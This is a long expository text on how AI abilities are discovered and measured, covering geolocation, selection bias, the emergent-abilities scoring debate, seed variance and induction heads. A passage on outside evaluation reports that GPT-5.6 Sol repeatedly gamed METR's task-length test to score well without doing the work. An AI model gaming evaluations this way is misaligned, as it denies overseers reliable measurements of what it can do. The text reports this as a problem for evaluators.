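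Less formal trials can fill part of this gap. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that early testers could do tasks that had been nearly impossible with a model only weeks older. Companies choose which testers to quote, but the software developer Simon Willison wrote a year later that this judgement had held up (*Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, 2026).

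Outside evaluators are independent of developers, and they sometimes get unusual access. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an evaluation group, examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and gave it non-public information about the models' abilities. METR was assessing whether AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes, not conducting a general search for abilities.

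Evaluators who have access to a model may still not get a usable result. *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* recounts METR's attempt in June 2026 to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own. The model repeatedly found ways to score well without doing the work. The estimates ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated those attempts, and METR considered them meaningless. Evaluators can also underestimate a model's abilities. McFadyen and colleagues call their own results a conservative lower bound because they used one simple harness and no elaborate search methods.

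There is no good figure for the share of new abilities that testing before release misses, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate one without a complete list of what a model can do. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most tests for unwanted behaviour cover too little, do not resemble ordinary use and are easy for a model to recognise as tests.

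Developers can test a new model by taking anonymised conversations with an earlier model and having the new one write the next response, as OpenAI now does. This gives them a much more realistic sample of requests. It is less promising for finding new abilities, because people mostly ask a model for things they think it can do, so few of the old conversations will contain a request that makes sense only for the new model.

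### Locating photographs

In April 2025, users found that OpenAI's o3 could often tell where a photograph was taken, even when it showed no landmark. The model could crop and enlarge parts of the picture while it reasoned. A TechCrunch article, reproduced in All Global News' *Reverse Location Search with ChatGPT*, noted that OpenAI's safety report on o3 did not specifically address this use.

o3 came out on 16 April, and on 18 April PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) described users using it to guess where photos were taken. The software engineer Sean Goedecke therefore exaggerates the delay in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* when he writes that nobody noticed the ability for two weeks, until the journalist Kelsey Piper posted about it.

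Researchers had already measured the ability in earlier models. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, published in February 2025, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues tested models on 1,602 images from Google Street View. The median error was 216 km for GPT-4o and 183 km for OpenAI's o1. For eight volunteers, most of whom had hardly played location-guessing games, it was more than 3,600 km. The version of GPT-4o they tested dated from August 2024, so the ability was at least eight months old when o3, which was better at the task, made it famous.

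A convincing example needs careful checking. Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, gave o3 a photograph of a house and some hills near his home in El Granada, California. The model guessed a town about 200 miles away and named the El Granada area as its second choice. He had switched off ChatGPT's memory so that o3 could not use his earlier conversations. He argued that it had not read the coordinates stored in the image file, because then its first guess would have been right. Later he learned that o3 had been given his approximate location anyway. He repeated the test with screenshots of photographs from Madagascar and Buenos Aires, which removed the stored data, and the answers were still convincing.

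Goedecke later tested models on 200 photographs. With a simple prompt, o3's median error was 83 km, and 29% of its guesses were within 25 km. The newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did worse, with median errors of 163 km and 157 km. Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, had seen a similar decline in 2025, when it scored 24 models on its staff's holiday photographs. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a reprint of Bellingcat's article, describes GPT-5 as considerably worse than the older o4-mini-high. An ability that no developer set out to create can also disappear without the developer noticing, unless someone keeps testing for it.

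### 3D models and games

Experienced users can come to notice an ability that has been growing for months, as Willison's account of 2026 shows with 3D modelling. In November he wrote that the leading models had become very good at it in the previous four months. He had first noticed the ability in Claude Fable 5, released in June, and thought it was much stronger in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 4 models. He asked them to build objects in Blender, a 3D design program, or to write code that draws 3D scenes in a web browser. He did not know whether developers had trained for this directly or it was a by-product of work on robotics.

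His view of the models' ability to design games changed more abruptly. In August he had Fable 5 build a raccoon heist game, which looked right but played badly. GPT-5.6 Sol did better, though its game became dull after about 90 seconds. In September he told an audience that making a game fun still seemed to be something only people could do. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and within the next four weeks he asked it to make his strategy game "a LOT more fun". The model spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining.

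This is one person's judgement of a few games, with no success rate. He doesn't report giving an earlier model the same instruction and 12 hours to work, so some of the improvement may have come from the request rather than from Opus 5.5. At two conferences since then, other people have shown him games that he considered worthwhile, which makes a fluke less likely. To measure the ability, someone could have several models improve the same games, then ask players to rate the versions without knowing which model made each one.

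### Selection

People tend to publish their best results. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time and 1,000 people try it once, about 50 of them will have a success to post. Someone who reads those 50 posts and none of the 950 failures will think the model is reliable.

Chance can also make a model look capable in an experiment that counts the best of several attempts. In one of the Veo tests, the model had to line up the one to nine animals in a picture, and the scorer counted the animals in the last frame. A program that guessed a number at random would be right at least once in ten attempts with probability 1 − (8/9)^10, or 69%. Veo 3's best result of 93% is well above that. Veo 2 performed at about the level of chance, but would have looked fairly capable without this baseline.

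Selection can also make a prompt seem responsible for results the model would have produced without it. Piper built a long prompt for o3 by asking the model after each mistake how it could have avoided the error, then adding its answer to the prompt. Many people tried the prompt, saw good location guesses and concluded that it worked. In Goedecke's test, the median error was 102 km with the long prompt and 83 km with a short one. The comparison took him about six hours and cost about $15, but apparently nobody had made it in the week or so when many people were writing about the prompt.

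Discoveries also cluster in the areas testers happen to try. Many of GPT-3's first outside users were software developers, who asked it to write software. Location guessing was already a popular online game, whose players could recognize a good guess. The DeepMind researchers mostly tried standard problems from their own field, computer vision. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) notes that another group then tried a similar approach on medical images and found that video models could outline organs in CT scans and forecast later stages of a scan.

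## The argument that sudden abilities are produced by the way they are scored

GPT-3's three-digit addition became the standard example of an ability that appears suddenly as models grow. In 2023, three researchers at Stanford University argued that most such appearances come from how researchers score the answers. In their view, the models had been improving steadily, and an all-or-nothing score hid the improvement until it was nearly complete. The argument explains some of the reported jumps well, but its assumptions fit some tasks much better than others.

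### The abilities that seemed to jump

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Scores stay near the level of guessing up to some critical scale and then rise well above it. They conclude that nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the trend of the smaller models. The definition combines two properties, which the Stanford researchers later called sharpness and unpredictability. Either can occur without the other, since a steep rise may be foreseeable and a gradual one may begin at a scale that nobody foresaw.

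In the figures that Ganguli and colleagues collected, GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition was under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Gopher's score on MMLU also rose, from under 30% to 60%. A family of Google models wrote programs that solved the given problem 6% of the time at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

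The Google result is modest, since 87% of the programs still failed, but the models on either side of the rise differ only twofold in size. By contrast, GPT-3's largest version is 13 times the size of the next one down, and Gopher's is 39 times, so gradual improvement could look sudden in those two cases.

Researchers have also misjudged why models fail at a given scale. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. OpenAI suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a different kind of model of about the same size. According to Wei and colleagues, Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without such a change.

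### The argument from scoring

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that strict scoring might make small, compounding gains look like a jump, though they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) developed this idea into a precise argument. It starts from the probability p that a model gets one token of the answer right. The loss on that token is −ln p, so if the loss falls smoothly as models grow, p rises smoothly.

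The next premise concerns exact-match scoring, under which an answer of L tokens earns a point only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

chance of a fully correct answer ≈ p^L

The table shows what this does to an answer of five tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Chance of getting all five right (p^5) | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
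| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with independent probability p, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. Each increase lowers the expected number of wrong tokens by one. The effect is stronger for longer answers. At p = 0.9, a model gets a one-token answer right 90% of the time and a 20-token answer right 12% of the time.

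On a small test set, a model with a low success rate will often score zero. If a model has a probability p = 0.3 of getting each token right, it gives a fully correct five-token answer about once in 400 attempts. On a test of 100 questions it will score zero 78% of the time, and a researcher may well report that the ability is absent. If there are also few large models to test, a smooth gain in p will look like the sudden appearance of a new ability.

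The argument is slightly different for multiple-choice questions, because the answer is a single choice. A model usually gets a point if it gives the correct option the highest probability. On a question with two options, a rise in the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. But the score on a whole test jumps only if many questions change from wrong to right at about the same model scale. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, they change at different scales and the total rises gradually.

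*From Approximation to Emergence* describes another way an overall score can mislead. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, and three successively larger models score 50%, 40% and 60% on them. On the hard half they score 10%, 20% and 40%. The overall scores are 30%, 30% and 50%, which looks like stagnation followed by a jump, even though the models improved on the hard questions at every step.

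Schaeffer and colleagues propose scores that give partial credit. For arithmetic they use token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. If the answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, the distance is roughly L(1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises. For multiple-choice questions they use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). Lower is better on both scores.

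### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3, because outsiders could run it. They had four versions, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. With exact-match scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the small models beat chance under exact match. The small models therefore had the ability at a low rate, whereas the definition by Wei and colleagues requires it to be absent from them.

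The smoothness is less certain because only four models were tested, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next. Most of the disputed rise happened between those two sizes, where there was no model to test.

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) also object that the graph of exact-match results with more test questions uses a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes an increase from below 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. They are right that the increase is still large, but nobody disputed its size. The logarithmic axis also makes visible the success rates of a fraction of a percent that the original studies had recorded as failure.

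For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from the BIG-bench suite. If sudden abilities are a property of models and tasks, they should appear under any reasonable score. The researchers found possible sudden abilities under at most 5 of the suite's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of cases that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% came from just two metrics, exact match and the usual multiple-choice rule. That percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-bench results that use those two metrics, since common metrics will produce many of the cases anyway.

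The count of 5 metrics depends on a formula called the emergence score. It divides the difference between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one size to the next:

emergence score = (best − worst) / √(median of the squared changes)

The emergence score is the range of the models' results divided by the median change from one model to the next larger one. It is negative if the worst result comes from a larger model than the best. Berti and colleagues report that the Stanford study required a score above 100, which they consider too strict. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which looks like a clear case of a jump. The range is 85 points and the median change is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. Berti and colleagues suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might also count, but that would still exclude their example.

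The researchers also rescored the public outputs of Google's LaMDA models. Tasks that had shown a jump under the multiple-choice rule no longer showed one under the Brier score. Berti and colleagues count three such tasks.

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in computer vision, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the reconstructions with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself, but judging whether one did so in GPT-3 or LaMDA requires the other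 evidence.

### Does loss on the task fall smoothly?

The first premise, that p rises smoothly, seems plausible because of scaling laws, but these describe average loss on text that contains very few sums. One can check how well they apply to arithmetic by working backwards from GPT-3's scores. Under the formula p^L, the loss on each token of the answer is −ln(score)/L, so for the score to rise from 8% to 80%, that loss must fall by 91%, whatever L is. Kaplan and colleagues' formula relating loss to model size predicts that going from 13 to 175 billion parameters lowers the overall loss by only about 18%.

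The loss on sums may still have fallen smoothly, but if so it fell far faster than the loss on text in general, and the general law gives no reason to expect that. The premise therefore needs evidence from the task itself. Wei and colleagues measured loss on six BIG-bench tasks that they considered emergent in LaMDA, and on all six it improved among small models whose accuracy was close to chance. This supports the Stanford argument, since the small models were getting better in a way that accuracy did not show. However, on the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve also had an "elbow" where it began to fall faster, at the same scale where accuracy rose sharply, so strict scoring does not account for all of the sudden improvement on those tasks.

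### Errors that come together

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that a model's error rate varies from token to token, and that errors on different tokens are not independent. For example, a mistake in carrying can spoil several digits at once. In an extreme case, a model applies the right procedure to half of all sums and gets every digit wrong in the rest. Its chance of getting any one digit right is 0.5. The formula predicts that it will get 3% of five-digit answers right, but it gets 50%. Here the exact-match score equals the score per digit, so strict marking cannot turn a smooth rise into a steep one. The closer a model comes to this extreme, the less of a jump the scoring rule can explain.

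Schaeffer and colleagues defend the formula by pointing out that GPT-3's accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as it would if errors were independent. This is reasonable evidence that the approximation is good enough for these tasks, but it is not conclusive, because longer answers generally come from larger numbers, which also make the problem harder.

Partial credit can also make a badly wrong answer look nearly right. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. If each digit is a token, the answer 2724 is only one edit from correct, though it is off by 7000. A model can reduce its edit distance without being able to add, by learning that such sums usually have four or five digits or by getting the last digit right. Some of the smooth improvement under edit distance may therefore be improvement at something easier than addition.

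### Abrupt results under continuous scores

Some jumps remain under scores that give partial credit, which would not happen if strict scoring were the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues had already found this on three BIG-bench tasks with written answers, where the jump appeared under every metric that BIG-bench provided. These included BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer.

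Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and ROUGE are also far from smooth. The standard version of BLEU counts matching sequences of one, two, three and four words and multiplies the results together. A correct three-word answer contains no four-word sequence, so it scores zero. In simulations, a version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. The reply considerably weakens the evidence from BLEU and ROUGE, but it does not address BLEURT, a score computed by a trained language model, under which Wei and colleagues also saw the jump.

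*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides a stronger counterexample. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, tested them about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted each score against the model's loss at the time. On eight of twelve benchmarks, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, all three models scored no better than guessing until their loss had fallen to about 2.2.

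Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This score has no threshold and doesn't require a long string of correct tokens, but it showed the same delayed start, followed by gradual improvement. The result supports the claim that an ability can be absent up to some point and then appear, but not the claim that it leaps from nothing to competence.

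The Brier score, by contrast, improved even before the threshold. Du and colleagues warn that a better Brier score does not always mean that a model has become better at the task. For example, a model might know none of the answers to a set of four-option questions but always put all its confidence in one option. It is right a quarter of the time, with a Brier score of 0, and wrong the rest of the time, with a score of 2, for an average of 1.5. If it learns to spread its confidence evenly, its score becomes 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. This halves its error, although it has learned none of the answers and still gives the correct option an average probability of 25%.

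The Stanford case relied on the Brier score in its test on LaMDA, so some of LaMDA's smooth improvement may have come from better-judged confidence. Wei and colleagues observed something similar on three multiple-choice tasks. As LaMDA grew, its loss on the correct answers fell, but so did its loss on the incorrect ones, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose substantially. Below that scale, larger models were better at assigning probabilities in general but hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

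Berti and colleagues cite another case, in which Gu and colleagues mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies were too small a share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share, or a critical model size, it began to learn them. The transition appeared in the loss itself, so a scoring threshold cannot have caused it.

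The survey also reports opposing evidence from Sun and Wang, who analysed public leaderboard results for two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models. They found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. Scores changed gradually, though not always upwards. This is a useful check on claims based on a few famous models. But a leaderboard mixes models with different designs and training data, and if each family improves suddenly at a different size, the average over thousands of models will still be smooth.

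Several recent studies have looked for the same problem within single training runs, also using continuous measures. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compared the probabilities that a model gave to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical counterpart. For most grammatical phenomena, the margin between them generally grew over the same stretch of training as accuracy did. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found simultaneous breaks in several continuous statistics of the text that small models produced. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that performance on a special test suite swung back and forth during training, even when scored by the difference in probability between correct and incorrect answers. These results make it hard to maintain that all abrupt change comes from strict scoring,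 though they do not settle what happened between one size of GPT-3 and the next.

### A smooth curve found afterwards

Even when partial credit makes an improvement look gradual, the improvement may still be hard to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves when the largest model already existed and they could inspect its answers. Someone with only the smaller models would have had to choose the right score, extend its curve and convert the result into a success rate. Wei and colleagues saw loss improve where accuracy was flat, but found no straightforward way to use the loss to predict when accuracy would rise.

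Converting per-token accuracy into a success rate for whole answers magnifies small forecasting errors. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the next model will get each token right with probability 0.90, and the true figure is 0.95. For a 20-token answer in which every token must be right, the predicted success rate is 12% and the actual rate is 36%.

Choosing a metric after seeing the results creates another problem, which Schaeffer and colleagues raise against the original reports. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which gives about 88,000 combinations (the paper gives a total of about a million), so a few will show a jump by chance. Likewise, a researcher looking for smooth improvement can try dozens of metrics on a given task, and one may well produce a smooth curve. That curve is weak evidence unless there was a reason to prefer the metric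 beforehand.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), a theoretical paper that favours the scoring explanation, proposes a fairer test. A researcher would fit a continuous score on the models below the apparent threshold, use it to predict the scale at which the strict score should rise sharply, and compare that prediction with the observed jump. A break in the continuous score would count against the scoring explanation. The later forecasting literature, covered below, can be read largely as attempts at this test.

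Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people judge answers by a threshold. Someone who needs the total of an invoice, for example, can't use an answer with only four of its five digits correct. If users need the whole answer to be right, the scoring argument explains the sudden jump in scores, but what they can do with the model still increases suddenly.

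### How far the claim reaches

The Stanford paper is more cautious than its title. Schaeffer and colleagues state that language models may have emergent abilities, and that their claim concerns some of the cases others had reported. They also regard their account as compatible with rival ones. In one, the curve of performance against scale has real breaks. In another, a model learns many separate small skills, each fairly abruptly, but the overall loss looks smooth because some skills are needed for the training text more often than others.

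Recent surveys mostly take this middle position, with more emphasis on the exceptions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since other researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal workings. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Berti and colleagues are the most critical of the Stanford paper, and point to a newer explanation in which training runs that start from different random seeds have different outcomes near a threshold.

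*From Approximation to Emergence* treats the two explanations as compatible. A model may slowly acquire several components of a skill and then combine them into a new procedure, while the benchmark records only the final success. Before anyone claims emergence, the book recommends using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompt, removing worked examples from the prompt, and looking inside the model for signs of earlier progress. The advice about worked examples has some experimental support. Berti and colleagues describe a study of four model families on 22 tasks in which apparent emergence remained on only two tasks when the prompt contained no examples.

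Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, whose 2025 paper the same survey discusses, think the dispute has focused on the wrong evidence. They argue that in physics and biology, emergence means that a system has reorganised itself so that a simpler, higher-level description is enough to predict its behaviour. A curve of test scores, smooth or abrupt, cannot establish this. Researchers would have to find the mechanism inside the model and show that it explains the ability. According to Berti and colleagues, researchers have yet to examine most of the 137 emergent abilities in Wei's catalogue this way.

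## Evidence that some abilities do arrive suddenly during training

Most studies of sudden abilities compare one finished model per size. But two training runs of the same design can turn out differently depending on the random seed, the number that determines the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models, varying only the seed at each size. On some tasks, the runs split into a group that had learned the task and a group that had not. The chance that a run learned the task rose gradually with model size.

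### Different outcomes from the same design

In the addition experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. A model that has only learned to handle sums of familiar lengths will fail this test. They made the task easier by marking which digits belong together and by having the models write answers backwards, starting with the ones digit, where carrying begins. In the other experiment, models had to count from one number to another, training on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then producing sequences of 60. The researchers used 200 seeds for addition and 250 for counting at each model size.

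At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low, which can make a gradual trend look sudden. In the invented example below, a failed run scores 2% and a successful one scores 90%, and only the chance of success changes with size.

| Relative size | Chance of success | Average of many runs | Most common score | Researcher A, one run per size | Researcher B, one run per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
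| 1 | 5% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 40% | 37% | 2% | 2% | 90% |
| 8 | 60% | 55% | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| 16 | 80% | 72% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 32 | 95% | 86% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The average score rises steadily with model size. Researcher A sees no progress over an eightfold increase and then a jump of 88 points, while Researcher B sees the ability appear, disappear and return. With these probabilities, about 55% of researchers who train one model per size will see a single clean jump, and nearly all the others will see the score fall at least once.

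The addition models behaved in much the same way. Their most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more smoothly. The share of runs with an accuracy above 20% also rose more smoothly, except for a sharper rise between two and three layers. In the counting experiment, the models that shared seed 93 produced a sharp jump across sizes, while those that shared seed 205 produced a nearly straight line. The same seed gives unrelated starting parameters in models of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate draws, and seed 93 has no special property that carries over from one size to the next.

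Random variation between training runs can also make a larger model look worse. When Zhao and colleagues widened their four-layer counting models, average accuracy first fell and then recovered. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, so the average fell because runs were less likely to succeed.

### Minimum capacity

Some models are too small to learn a task with any seed. Single-layer models trained to count were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but they never succeeded on longer sequences at any width the researchers tried. In the addition experiment, highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for the task. Trying more seeds does not help a model below this capacity. The chance of success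 then rises gradually as models grow beyond it.

The size at which most runs succeed can be much larger than the smallest size that can learn the task. In the invented table, a model of size 1 can learn the task, but most runs don't succeed until size 8. Researcher A would have put the threshold at 16. One failed run at a given size is therefore poor evidence that models of that size cannot learn a task. If 5% of runs succeed, a researcher needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

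### Do the clusters depend on the scoring?

Zhao and colleagues had scored the sums by exact match, which can create a jump by itself. They therefore rescored each answer by its worst token, the one with the highest loss when the model sees the correct digits before it. This score has no cut-off and changes smoothly with the losses. They did not use the average loss because errors are rare, and one wrong digit among 40 would hardly affect it. The two clusters remained, although the failed runs in the counting task were more spread out. So a cut-off did not create the clusters, but the worst-token score still gives a single error a lot of weight.

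They also tested larger language models, which are too expensive to train from scratch many times. Instead, they made 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of each copy with different random numbers. They then trained each copy on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to 0%. At 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, all copies reached that level at 10%.

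The loss on MMLU also formed clusters, and a statistical test gave strong evidence against a single cluster (p < 0.001). The loss on the training text formed one smooth peak, as expected from scaling laws. But guessing yields 25% on MMLU, so the groups differed mainly in whether a copy had learned to reply with one of the permitted options, which is a modest ability. The 80 copies also shared most of their starting parameters, so they were not fully independent runs.

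A third experiment trained small models from scratch, with 80 seeds per design, to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead will write "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fitted both rules. On sentences where the two rules give different questions, the three-layer models scored around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The larger models applied one rule consistently, but the seed affected which rule they learned.

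### What changes inside the model

Zhao and colleagues examined finished models, so their results do not show when a successful run learns its task. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues followed runs over time in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). They studied Pythia, a family of open language models with copies, or checkpoints, saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Most of these runs come from *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 runs to the original suite.

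A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens as it processes the current one, giving each earlier token a weight. The model has many attention heads, and each calculates its own set of weights, called an attention pattern.

The researchers started with a single prompt that has one correct next token. In the copying task, the prompt contains a string that ends in 9, followed by the same string without the 9. They counted a run as having the ability if 9 was its most probable next token at the end of training. All ten runs passed at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. The researchers then searched for each successful run's first checkpoint with the right answer. Runs of the same size first answered correctly at widely different times, and larger models did so earlier on average.

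Whether 9 ranks first is an all-or-nothing measure, so they also tracked the probability of 9. It stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. For most of the 143,000-step run, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the rise took less than 1% of training. It may have been gradual within that interval.

The attention patterns changed in the same interval. One head, which had spread its weights almost evenly, now concentrated them on the previous token, and another now concentrated on the token to be copied. To test whether such changes caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues ran the prompt through the checkpoint just after the jump and recorded every head's pattern. They ran the same prompt through the checkpoint just before the jump, replacing one head's pattern with the recorded one without changing the parameters. They repeated this for each head, set aside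 those that had only shifted weight to the first token, and picked the 16 with the largest effect on the probability of the right answer. Replacing all 16 patterns at once gave the earlier checkpoint most of the later one's performance.

They found similar results when the model had to complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. In the last task, one head gave a large weight to "John" before the jump, and afterwards moved most of it to "Mary", the correct answer.

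This is better evidence than a coincidence in timing because the researchers changed only the attention patterns. The earlier checkpoint could evidently use the right information once it had the right attention weights, so the main obstacle was learning those weights. But some of the gain comes from the method itself, since the replacement patterns came from a model that had already solved the same prompt, and the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on that prompt.

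The abrupt rise also occurs separately for each prompt. Within the same run, the model learned to copy different strings at different steps, so an average over many strings would rise more gradually. In a wider test, only seven of the ten largest models could copy every string. Copying different strings within a run still relied on some of the same heads. For two strings, each with a set of 16 heads, about 23% of the combined heads were in both sets, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

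Baherwani and colleagues used artificial puzzles to study why attention patterns are hard to learn. In one, a model is given 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more, each of which is 1 if an odd number of a particular three of the original bits are 1. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and finding two of the right three doesn't help, because the third still decides the answer. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply. They traced one of these drops to two attention heads that had jointly found the right bits for one output bit. When they biased the model's attention towards the right bits from the start, it learned the whole puzzle smoothly and almost at once.

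Longer inputs made learning harder. In another puzzle, each cell in a row depended on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. The models made no progress in 10,000 training steps when the rows had 512 cells, but with the same kind of help, the loss began to fall after about 100 steps.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) had described a similar sudden change four years earlier. The paper studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes B more probable as the next token. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that gives each token information about the one before it.

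Induction heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict what followed. The researchers measured this by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th, a difference that grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, a model became better at finishing the name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier.

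One-layer models cannot normally form induction heads, and they showed no such improvement. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that a single layer could combine information about a token and the one before it, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier than before. This is useful causal evidence because, as Barez and colleagues point out, removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on it at that stage, not that its formation produced the ability. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence.

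Later work found that some of the change is gradual. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that induction heads appear suddenly in Pythia models around step 1,000. Function-vector heads, another kind that helps a model apply a task shown in examples, develop gradually from about step 16,000. The models' accuracy at learning from examples starts to improve when induction heads appear and then keeps rising slowly.

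The timing can also be far from random. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the number of training tokens N at which induction heads form with

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of text sequences per training step and C is their length in tokens. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, and for 512 such sequences about 407 million. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and three seeds gave similar results.

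This seems to conflict with the wide spread that Baherwani and colleagues found. The difference may be that ordinary text is full of repeated word pairs, which give every run plenty of practice at induction, while learning rarer patterns depends more on chance. In the Pythia experiments, too, even small models learned to complete a repeated word fairly early. Where seeds do differ, there may be early signs. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), for example, uses the formation of the previous-token head to predict when induction will appear.

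### Grokking

In grokking, a network begins to succeed on new examples long after its loss on the training data has become low, whereas in the jumps described so far the training loss can itself fall suddenly. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of a table of divisions in modular arithmetic. The network was nearly perfect on that half within 1,000 steps but took almost a million to do as well on the other half.

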